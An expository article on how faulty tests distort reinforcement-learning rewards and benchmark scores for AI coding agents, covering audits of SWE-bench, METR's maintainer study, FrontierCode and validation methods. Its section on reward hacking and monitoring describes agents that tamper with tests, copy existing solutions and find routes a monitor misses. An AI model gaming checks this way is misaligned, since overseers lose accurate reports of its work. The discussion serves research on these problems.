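In one example of a false failure, an issue asked developers to phase out a feature and warn its users, but gave no wording for the warning. A hidden test required the exact sentence that the original developers had written. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed only because they worded it differently. The advantage formula then rewarded the model for matching a sentence it had not been shown.

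The audit found that 55% of the 2,001 tasks it assessed had at least one test that rejects correct fixes. Two families of language models rated each requirement in the tests, and a suspected fault counted only if the tests rejected an actual alternative fix that followed the issue. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect requirements by hand and agreed that, for 33 of them, neither the issue nor the existing code specified the required detail. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but the problem is clearly common in this collection.

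### How many rewarded attempts are correct

The effect of false passes depends on how often the agent is right. Suppose it makes N attempts, of which a share p are correct. Let s be the chance that a correct attempt passes and f the chance that a wrong one does. Then Nps correct attempts and N(1 − p)f wrong ones earn the reward. Dividing the first number by the total gives the share of rewarded attempts that are correct:

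ps/(ps + (1 − p)f).

Suppose the tests pass 95% of correct attempts (s = 0.95) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.1). If half of the attempts are correct, the share of rewards that go to correct code is 0.475/(0.475 + 0.05), or 90%. If only a tenth are correct, the share is 0.095/(0.095 + 0.09), or 51%, so nearly half of the rewards go to wrong code. The share falls because more of the attempts are wrong, even though the tests are equally good in both cases.

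*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) gives measured values for f. It compares two versions of a model that writes tests to judge proposed repairs. On the same set of repairs, the version trained by reinforcement learning rejected 87.4% of the incorrect ones (f = 0.126), and the version trained on examples rejected 73.0% (f = 0.27). The table uses these values and holds s at 0.95.

| Attempts that are correct | f = 0.1 | f = 0.126 | f = 0.27 |
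|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 88% | 78% |
| 10% | 51% | 46% | 28% |
| 1% | 9% | 7% | 3% |

Audits of real training data give very different error rates. Zhang, Xu and colleagues collected 1,854 distinct solutions that passed the tests, all from a fairly small model. They confirmed that 26.1% were wrong. Both families of judges called another 36.6% correct, and the rest remained undetermined.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined two collections of solutions that had passed their tests and were then used to train two public coding agents. Of the solutions that differed from the reference fix, a language model judged 6.9% of 873 wrong in one collection and 5.4% of 485 in the other. Rajan counted a solution as wrong only if it failed on a case that the issue describes, whereas the SWE-Gym audit counted damage to other behaviour. The agents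 and tasks also differed, so neither figure is a general rate.

### Finding faulty tasks

The Qwen Team built an agent to judge tasks and remove faulty ones before training. It can read the project, run commands and inspect the tests. It checks whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests match the instruction.

The researchers compared the judge's decisions with human labels using F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Given worked examples and the reference fix, the judge scored 90.8 on clarity but 81.2 on the match between instruction and tests. The match is harder to assess because the judge has to work out from the source code what the tests cover.

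Tasks that the Qwen model never solved were faulty much more often than those it solved regularly. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern. In their sample, 74% of the never-solved tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks that the model sometimes solved. Developers who take a zero success rate as a sign of difficulty will therefore often mistake a faulty task for a hard one.

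Dropping never-solved tasks does little to remedy faulty tests. Under the advantage formula, a task on which every attempt fails teaches the model almost nothing, though it wastes computing time. In the SWE-Gym study, never-solved tasks with faulty tests supplied only 0.9% of the groups from which the model could learn, while faulty tasks that it sometimes solved supplied 19.5%. A filter based on success rates keeps all of these sometimes-solved tasks.

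Training results support checking the tests themselves. After the Qwen Team filtered tasks with its judge, the trained model did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, with 512 tasks in each set, matched difficulty and three runs per set. Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than models trained on the original tasks. Dropping the never-solved tasks gave no gain on average over both benchmarks.

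### How much harm false passes do

On average, a correct attempt earns s and a wrong one earns f, a difference of J = s − f. With the values above, J is 0.85. If J were zero, the reward would carry no information about correctness. *Rate or Fate* (2026) tested the effect of J by adding random errors to the rewards of a model learning to write Python. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, the model still learned when J was positive, though more slowly or to a lower final level. It learned nothing when J was zero and collapsed when J was negative.

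Real tests, however, do not err at random. A wrong program that passes once will normally pass every time, so the model can learn to produce it. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training models with randomly corrupted test results and acknowledges that these controlled experiments do not cover such persistent errors.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a faulty check depends less on how often it errs than on whether the model can find the error and exploit it repeatedly. They cite an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word. After training, the model got 0.6% of its arithmetic answers right, compared with 85.6% when the checker was sound.

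That flaw was planted and easy to trigger. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that were already present in a set of short Python problems. One group of models trained with the original tests, about three per problem, and another trained instead with about 105 additional tests per problem. After 400 training steps, the second group was only 0.20 points ahead on new problems, and the analysis ruled out, with 95% confidence, a gap of more than 0.75 points. About half of the rewarded false passes were confirmed bugs, so the original tests were rewarding wrong code. The main experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards.

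Two studies of larger repair tasks found different effects from strengthening the tests. For 4,889 tasks, Liu and colleagues strengthened tests that had accepted wrong solutions. The model trained with the new tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the one trained with the old tests never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. Zhang, Xu and colleagues added tests to 143 of their 512 audited tasks and found no detectable change. The added tests caught only a quarter of the false passes, which may explain the difference between the studies. Chance may also explain it, because Liu and colleagues ran each version only once.

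### Reward hacking and monitoring

Some false passes occur because the tests miss an honest mistake. Others come from reward hacking, in which the agent earns the reward by exploiting the check instead of doing the intended task. For example, it may interfere with the tests or copy an existing solution.

Reward hacking is not always a false pass, although *The Verification Horizon* treats it as one. A copied solution may be correct, but the agent is learning to look for answers instead of repairing software, and no test of the finished code can detect that. In the Qwen Team's training data, attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all attempts, so the reward was encouraging the habit.

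The team therefore added a monitor that records the agent's commands, network access, file changes and final solution, and compares them with a list of suspicious patterns. A match leads to a penalty. After each stage of training, another agent reviews a sample of attempts for new shortcuts and adds recurring ones to the list.

The researchers compared models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. They call a passing attempt "clean" if the monitor did not flag it and "hacked" if it did. The last row of the table is the sum of the two.

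| Average over three benchmarks | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Clean passes | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Hacked passes | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitored model passed the tests less often overall, so it would have ranked lower on an ordinary score than the model that hacked more. In the unmonitored run, the clean rate fell sharply late in training, even though the pass rate could remain high.

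These results depend on the monitor, which was used both to penalize the agent in training and to decide which passes counted as clean. An agent that had learned a shortcut the monitor could not detect would also count as clean. A clean pass can also be a false pass, because the monitor checks only the agent's conduct, and only the tests check whether the code is correct.

Another defence is to remove the opportunity to hack. Liu and colleagues found hacking in 19 of 60 trials in an ordinary environment. When they cut off access to existing solutions, they found no hacking, and the pass rate fell from 65% to 50%. The Qwen Team blocked several routes to existing solutions before training, but its agents found others.

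### Whether a fixed check can last

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward can remain effective as agents become more capable, and that checks must develop alongside them. Part of this follows from the advantage formula, because once an agent solves every task in a collection, all its rewards are equal and it learns nothing more from them. That problem requires harder tasks, though the old tests may still be perfectly accurate.

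The stronger claim is that better agents make the same tests less trustworthy. The odds that a rewarded attempt is correct are

(p/(1 − p)) × (s/f).

If an agent improves from 10% to 50% correct, the first factor grows ninefold. If s stays the same, f would also have to grow ninefold, from 0.1 to 0.9, to cancel the benefit. So improvement makes the reward more reliable unless the agent gets much better at producing wrong code that passes, or switches from solving tasks to exploiting the check.

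There is some evidence that an agent could learn to exploit gaps in its tests. Rajan asked two models to write wrong solutions that would pass the tests of 49 tasks. The older model succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the stronger one on 57.8%. But these models were told to look for gaps, while an agent in training has to come across a gap before the reward can reinforce exploiting it. In Zhang's experiment with small models, wrong solutions that passed the tests did not become more common during training, even when training ran twice as long.

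Larger jobs may give an agent more room to satisfy the tests without building what the user wanted. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents visible tests of separate features, then runs hidden tests that combine the same features. The gap between the two pass rates grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. This trend doesn't show how the agent's ability affects the gap.

Some researchers already make the tests adapt. *Code-A1* (2026) trains one model to write code and another to write tests that expose its mistakes. *EvolveCoder* (2026) strengthens a collection of tests over several rounds, using the solutions that models propose, and reports steadier training and better code with more rounds. The final collection is fixed, though, so the result is better evidence for stronger tests than for tests that keep changing.

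The Qwen Team's own experiment does not settle the question either, because it compares an updated monitor with no monitor. Testing the claim would require a third model, trained with a monitor whose original list of patterns is never updated.

The claim that every fixed check must fail also seems too strong, and nobody has yet shown it. A sound proof checker doesn't become easier to fool as the agent improves, although a reward built on one can still mislead. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives partial credit to programs that compile but that the checker cannot verify, and warns that a rising reward need not mean progress on the original tasks. For ordinary tests and long jobs, regularly updating the checks is a sensible precaution.

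### Faults in the tests and faults in the specification

Better tests can fix only some of these problems. If a wrong solution passes because no test covers the option it ignores, a test for that option will catch it. If a test requires the exact wording of a warning, a developer can relax the test or put the wording in the issue.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues added the missing requirements to the issues. Their checks accepted 184 of 588 attempted repairs. On the repaired tasks, the model succeeded in an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts. In one case, adding one sentence raised the model's successes from zero to seven, so the task had looked difficult only because the issue left out a requirement.

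When an issue refers to a private conversation, the agent cannot know what the tests require, even if the tests are good. Someone with access to the conversation has to supply the requirement. A requirement inferred from the tests will include only what they check, not anything else the people in the conversation wanted.

A task's issue and test can also agree with each other and both be wrong. *The Verification Horizon* gives the example of a five-word request for code to delete a dataset, where the test expects a misspelled message. Adding that message to the issue would remove the false failure, since the agent would then know what to print. The reward would be accurate, but the agent would learn to reproduce the mistake. Someone would have to notice the misspelling and correct it in both the issue and the test.

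## Benchmark scores compared with maintainers' judgement

Benchmarks and training collections draw on the same material, so faulty tests distort scores as well as rewards. SWE-bench, from 2023, uses resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. As in the training tasks, the agent works from the issue and the unrepaired code. It submits a patch (a set of changes to the code), which must pass every test in a set the agent has not seen. These tests check whether the patch resolves the issue without breaking what worked before.

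Developers wrote these tests to check their own change, so the tests may cover behaviour that the issue doesn't mention. One example is a task from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its function nthroot_mod looks for numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, then x = 0 is a solution, but according to the issue, the function misses it. An agent that adds this solution resolves the issue but still fails the task, because the hidden tests also cover two other issues that the original pull request dealt with.

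### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove such tasks. According to *RealSWE* (2026), 93 professional developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500. OpenAI published the reduced set in August 2024, and AI companies made scores on it a standard part of their model announcements.

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether limits of the models or faults in the tasks explained the slow progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

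| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand details of implementation that the issue does not mention | 49 | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check features that the issue does not ask for | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| Any of these | 82 | 59.4% |

The SymPy task has wide tests, while a task from the code checker Pylint has narrow ones. The Pylint tests import a function called get_annotation. That name does not appear in the issue, so a correct patch that gives the function a different name fails before any test runs.

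The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark. If no agent could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, which would leave the best models little room to improve. The audit was also likely to miss tests that are too lenient, because o3 would usually have passed those tasks.

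OpenAI's second complaint was contamination, meaning that models had been trained on some of the tasks and their solutions. To test for it, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a task and its solution and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns, and checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce details of some original fixes. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

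The two faults make each other worse. One task from Django, a web framework, has tests that require a parameter named edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning on this task included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A model that has memorized the project's history can pass a test like this, while an equally skilled model that hasn't will probably fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

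OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and showed fewer signs of contamination.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

That recommendation did not last. In eight months, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, in which an automatic filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, before a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

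The first review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark) and the second 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

Three of the four main faults make scores too low: overly strict tests, instructions that omit a requirement, and instructions that point to the wrong behaviour. The fourth, tests that cover too little of the requested feature, makes scores too high. The engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents.

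A pass rate of 80.3% means 587 tasks passed. If the engineers are right that only 482 tasks are sound, at least 105 of those passes came from broken tasks. By the agents' count, at least 56 did. Those passes could reflect lenient tests, lucky guesses about unstated requirements, or memory of the original fix, but the score counts them the same as sound work.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose. For existing benchmarks, Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Leaderboard operators would publish audit results, checks for leaked solutions, the hidden requirements that tests assume, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be especially useful for SWE-bench Pro, because readers could see whether removing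 the broken tasks changes the ranking of models.

### METR's study of merge decisions

Even corrected tests would not check much of what a project's maintainers consider before they merge a change, such as whether other developers can understand it. In March 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would accept patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

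METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, of which 265 had passed the tests. The patches came from five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

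The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub and either accepted it or requested changes, as they would in their projects. They could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, but METR told them the patches had passed tests. METR also removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, both of which helped the agents.

After adjustment for inconsistent reviewing, maintainers' acceptance rate for patches was on average 24 percentage points below the test score. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

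These figures count every patch that failed the tests as one that a maintainer would reject. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and they would have accepted a patch for only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that many of the tests reject correct solutions, but OpenAI examined only tasks that a fairly strong model kept failing, whereas METR's sample included weaker models that fail more often for ordinary reasons. A patch that fails an unfair test may also have other defects.

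### The baseline adjustment

The maintainers accepted only 32 of the 47 human patches (68%), even though their projects had merged all 47. Differences in taste explain some of the rejections. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejected ones must have been nearly acceptable.

METR therefore expresses each agent's acceptance rate as a share of the human rate. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, passes the tests on 70, and produces 34 patches that maintainers would accept. Its adjusted acceptance rate is

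0.34/0.68 = 0.50, or 50%.

The human patches pass all the tests, so the agent's test score stays at 70%. The gap between the two measures shrinks from 36 points to 20. In METR's data, the adjustment reduces the average gap from 34.9 points to 24.2.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers reject good patches from agents as often as they rejected the human ones. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 81%. METR's two average gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted about 23%. Dividing 23% by each end of the interval and subtracting the result from 58% gives a gap of 16 to 30 points. METR's published standard error of 2.7 points does not include this uncertainty, so the existence of a gap is much better established than its exact size.

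### Reasons for rejection

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch failed to solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not do what the issue asked. Claude Opus 4 passed more often than 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, mainly because the additional passing patches fell short on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models in this respect.

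Only some of these rejections reveal false passes, in which the tests accepted a patch that does not solve the problem. If a patch works but is badly written, the tests were correct to the extent that they check only whether it works, though the developers who have to change the code later will have more work. The 24-point gap is therefore not an error rate for the tests. Minor objections do not explain all of it either, because the results were very similar when METR counted a patch as successful if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

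The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while the human patches were the final versions that projects had merged. On a real project, developers usually revise a patch when maintainers request changes. METR acknowledges this difference. It does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The study therefore measures how often an agent's first submission is good enough to merge, which matters most to someone who plans to accept an agent's work without discussion.

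The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do much better. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores, with a difference of 9.6 points a year. Among only the models that were the best of their time, the difference was 4.1 points a year and could easily have been zero.

### FrontierCode

A more recent benchmark, FrontierCode, turns maintainers' standards into a score (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). It comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. For every task, they listed what a patch must do before they would merge it (the blockers) and what they would merely like to see.

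Ordinary tests check the patch's behaviour. If a valid patch uses different names from those in the tests, a language model can adapt the tests. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, and checks that the patch changes no more than necessary. Another language model grades readability and style against the maintainer's written criteria.

A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it earns a weighted share of all the criteria. The average score is therefore

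score = (share of patches that clear every blocker) × (average score of those patches).

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, keeps this method but uses larger tasks from more projects, with 43% more blockers. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. That score is not the share of its patches that maintainers would merge. If the patches that cleared every blocker averaged 80%, for example, then 61% of its patches cleared them all.

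One task from the first version shows how strict a blocker can be. The agent has to write a function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in the program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 called the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but the patch still failed the maintainer's criteria because the first line would be separated from the rest if someone later changed where the function sends its output.

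By OpenAI's standards, such a criterion might count as an overly strict test because it rejects a working patch. FrontierCode also penalizes agents for missing requirements not stated in the instructions, such as fixing the same bug in a neighbouring part of the program. Cognition and OpenAI both consider an unstated requirement fair if a competent developer could work it out from the code, and a fault in the task otherwise. Both rely on experts to make that judgement.

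FrontierCode's tasks differ from SWE-bench's, so low scores on FrontierCode do not by themselves show how far tests and maintainers disagree. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode. The choice of tasks alone can produce a large gap. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks in the first version of FrontierCode and 13.4% on the hardest 50. METR avoids this problem by comparing test results with maintainers' judgements of the same patches.

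The maintainers also never see the patches that FrontierCode scores. They set the criteria in advance, which programs and language models then apply. To find mistakes in the criteria, each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately bad patch, then writes a valid but unusual one to see whether it fails. Lu and colleagues report a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, based on their own analysis. Maintainers could check the scoring more directly by reviewing a sample of the scored patches without knowing the scores.

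Outsiders can partly repeat the measurements. *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* reports Artificial Analysis' own runs of 132 FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, with three attempts at each and a score of zero whenever the agent looked up a solution. But Cognition did not plan to publish the tasks when it launched the first version. Keeping them private makes contamination less likely, but it also prevents the kind of public audit that exposed the faults in SWE-bench.

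### SWE-bench Science

Tests are harder to write for scientific software, because a patch can violate a physical principle that no visible test covers. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 119 tasks from 98 GitHub projects in 20 scientific fields. The agent has to repair a known defect in 52 of the tasks, find the cause of an anomaly in 49, and connect several modules into a working whole in 18.

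The agent sees the scientific definitions it needs and a set of public tests. After it submits a patch, private tests check the patch under other conditions, such as a different input order or boundary. The researchers finalized each problem statement before the test writers and the reference patch writers could see each other's work, a sensible precaution against tests that accept only one solution.

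The best of eight agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed every private test on 47.9% of the tasks. This figure is not directly comparable with its public score of 96.6%, which is the average share of tests passed. By that measure, its private score was 75.1%. The difference of about 22 points is large for an agent that had passed nearly every test it could see.

Xu and colleagues examined the failures by hand and assigned each to one of four types.

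| Type of failure | All eight agents | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete scientific idea behind the repair | 177 (28%) | 24 |
| Repair of the visible symptom without tracing its cause | 98 (15%) | 2 |
| Repair that covers only part of the system | 211 (33%) | 21 |
| Repair that works for the observed case but not for others governed by the same principle | 153 (24%) | 11 |

Two of the tasks illustrate the last two types. In one, the program can load brain-scan data in several ways, so an agent that corrects the signal's sign in only one of them has repaired only part of the system. In the other, a program determines a molecule's symmetry during a reaction. Renumbering the atoms must not change the answer, so a repair that works for only one numbering does not implement that principle.

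Claude Opus 5 rarely fixed only a symptom, whereas each of the other agents did so 12 to 15 times. Most of its failures came from a mistaken scientific idea or an incomplete fix. The table excludes four more of its attempts that did not run to completion.

Giving agents more scientific background did not reliably help them. On 91 tasks, explanations and expert guidance raised the success rate of DeepSeek-V4-flash from 16.5% to 23.1% but lowered that of GPT-5.6 Sol from 36.3% to 31.9%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. In some of its failures, GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have accepted the supplied explanation without checking it.

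Experts shaped these tasks, but the scores are based on tests. The private tests are more demanding than most because they draw on scientific principles as well as on the original fix. However, a patch could give the same result however the atoms are numbered and still predict the wrong reaction rate, an error that only a comparison with measurements would reveal.

### What a merge decision is evidence of

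A maintainer reviewing a patch can question whether the issue asks for the right thing, which tests derived from the issue can't be used to check. If the issue is wrong, a maintainer who knows the project's users may reject a patch that follows it perfectly. A merge decision is therefore a form of validation, closest to NASA's conceptual validation, because the maintainer judges the code's fitness without observing it in use.

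Maintainers' judgement is also a prediction, and it is sometimes wrong. METR's reviewers rejected 15 of 47 patches that their own projects had merged, so either one of the two decisions was mistaken or the standard had changed. While preparing FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition often found overlooked edge cases in code that projects had already adopted, and in one project an agent discovered a security vulnerability. Four out of five reference solutions in the benchmark now differ from the original pull request.

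A merge decision is evidence of whether a patch suits one project's purposes, which include years of maintenance by other people. A scientist who needs a script for a single calculation may not care whether it follows anyone's conventions, but cares very much whether the number is right. That scientist learns little from a rejection over style, or from an acceptance by a maintainer who never tried the code on similar data. Maintainers can judge from the code whether a patch is likely to handle a large dataset, but someone has to run it on one to confirm that.

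## Checking the code under the conditions of its use

A validation test runs the code under conditions like those of its use and compares the results with a referent. Suppose a film crew plans to drop table-tennis balls from a 100 m tower and needs to know when each one will land. The crew could validate the version of the ball program that includes air resistance in six steps:

1. State the intended use. The camera will record from 2 s before the predicted landing until 2 s after it.
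2. Choose a referent. Timed drops from the tower are the best choice. A more detailed simulation would be cheaper, but it might share the program's mistakes.
3. Fix the acceptance criterion before seeing any results. Here the prediction must be within 2 s of the true landing time.
4. Sample the operating conditions. The test drops should cover the kinds of ball and weather that the crew expects.
5. Compare the predictions with the measured times, allowing for the uncertainty in both.
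6. State the domain of validation, for example "new balls, dropped 100 m in light wind".

The criterion for validation depends on the decision that the result will inform. The National Academies' *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) describes validation as assessing whether the real quantity lies within some tolerance of the prediction, and bases that tolerance on the model's intended use. Setting the tolerance early also matters, because people who had already seen an error of 2.5 s might persuade themselves that 3 s was good enough.

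The conditions the crew samples limit the domain for which it can claim validation. Measurements may be unavailable for the intended use itself, according to *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025), a teaching module from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

Many programs give answers that are either right or wrong. For these, the number of cases tested limits how low an error rate we can infer. If the program gets a share q of all cases wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen cases are all right is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives q ≈ 3/n. So if a program processes 300 invoices correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. This assumes that the 300 invoices are a random sample of those the program will process in use. If they all come from one country, we can't tell from them whether the program handles another country's date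 format.

### Separating the sources of disagreement

A program's output can differ from an experiment's result even if the equations are right, because someone measured the result badly or gave the program a wrong input. ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (V&V 20, 2009) gives a method for estimating how much of the difference could come from the equations.

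The simulated value S differs from the truth because of errors in the equations (δ_model), in the inputs (δ_input) and in the numerical solution (δ_num). The measured value D differs from the truth by the measurement error δ_D. Subtracting one from the other cancels the unknown truth:

E = S − D = δ_model + δ_input + δ_num − δ_D.

The crew can calculate E but not the separate errors. It can, however, estimate a standard uncertainty for each of them except the model error. If those errors are independent, the uncertainties combine to

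u = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²).

Take some invented figures. The program predicts S = 11.7 s and the drops average D = 12.3 s. The uncertainties are 0.05 s for the numerical solution, 0.4 s for the inputs and 0.2 s for the measurement. Then

E = 11.7 − 12.3 = −0.6 s and u = √(0.0025 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.45 s.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the model error lies within E ± 2u with about 95% probability, here between −1.5 and +0.3 s. This range includes zero, so the crew cannot tell whether the equations are wrong. The terminal speed might be wrong instead, since the program would return 12.3 s if it used 8.55 m/s rather than 9 m/s. But adopting that value because it fits would be calibration, and the crew would need other drops to test it.

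The inputs contribute 0.16 of the 0.2025 under the square root, so measuring the terminal speed more carefully would narrow the range much more than using a better stopwatch. If the crew cut the input uncertainty to 0.1 s and E stayed the same, the range would shrink to between −1.06 and −0.14 s, and the equations would very probably be missing something.

*On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2020) stresses that the procedure estimates the model error and is not a pass/fail exercise, so it does not settle whether the program is good enough. The crew cares about the total error of the prediction, which for these drops is E plus the measurement error. Its only uncertainty comes from the stopwatch, and it lies between about −1.0 and −0.2 s. The program therefore meets the 2 s criterion for the average drop under these conditions. Individual balls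 may scatter more widely, and the result is not evidence about drops in a strong wind.

A range that includes zero is also a bad reason to accept a model. If the crew had timed the drops so carelessly that u_D was 2 s, the range would run from −4.7 to +3.5 s, which still includes zero, but the crew would know less. *A General Model Validation and Testing Tool* (2019) endorses the principle that artificially widening the uncertainty should not make a model easier to validate, and compares doing so on purpose to scientific misconduct. One safeguard is to require the whole range to lie within the tolerance, because a careless experiment then makes acceptance harder.

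### Eight scientific software projects

In July 2026, OpenAI published *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues on coding agents in scientific computing, mostly in biology. It collects accounts of eight projects from the people who ran them. Each project needed something to compare the agents' work with.

| Software | What the agents did | Main referent |
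|---|---|---|
| MHCflurry, which predicts the protein fragments that immune cells can detect | Moved it to another machine-learning library | Predictions of the old version |
| rustar-aligner, which finds where pieces of RNA sequence belong in a genome | Rewrote an older program, STAR, in the language Rust | STAR's output |
| RustQC, which checks the quality of RNA data | Combined 15 tools into one | Output of the original tools |
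| HelixForge, which inserts mutations into real DNA data | Redesigned the process for graphics processors | The requested mutations, and an existing tool's results |
| hifiasm, which assembles genomes | Made it faster | The old version's results on simulated DNA |
| cyvcf2, which reads files of genetic variants | Modernized how developers build and release it | Existing tests |
| bayesm, which fits statistical models | Rewrote it in Rust and added new methods | The original package, and simulated data with known answers |
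| HI.SIM, which simulates DNA data | Made it faster | Exact output of the old version |

Most of these referents are older programs rather than measurements, so a copy that repeated the original's mistakes would still pass. That is acceptable for many users of STAR, because their other software and earlier results depend on its behaviour, but someone who wants to know where a piece of RNA actually came from needs a different referent.

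STAR has more than 20,000 lines of code and no longer seems to have an active maintainer. The agents rewriting it stalled at about 90% agreement because several bugs overlapped, and fixing any one made the test results worse. The team then let the agents add debugging output to STAR itself and follow individual reads (short pieces of sequence) through both programs until the two diverged. On 10,000 yeast reads, the final agreement was 99.815% for single reads and 99.883% for paired ones, excluding cases where STAR chooses at random between equally good positions. Neither program placed a read that the other failed to place.

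Those percentages cover five properties of each result, such as the position and a score for how certain that position is. The team also tried rustar-aligner inside nf-core/rnaseq, a widely used pipeline that passes RNA data through a series of programs, and found faults that the five properties did not cover. One shifted the quality values by 33, which doubled the reported average quality. Another left out information that a later program needed, which made its estimates of gene activity worse. The output therefore had serious faults despite 99.8% agreement on the selected properties.

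Tests on real data also showed a smaller benefit in the hifiasm project, where the agent's changes reduced the running time by 25.1% on simulated DNA but by only 14.7% on reads from a human chromosome. The results on the human data barely changed, with the number of overlaps between reads differing by 43 out of 10.77 million.

In the bayesm project, more varied simulated data was enough to expose the faults. The agents added a method that explores the plausible values of a model's parameters in steps. The steps should be longer for parameters with a wider range of plausible values, but the agents' code made them shorter. The code passed the early tests because all the parameters had similar ranges, and it failed on a model in which one range was about nine times as wide as the others.

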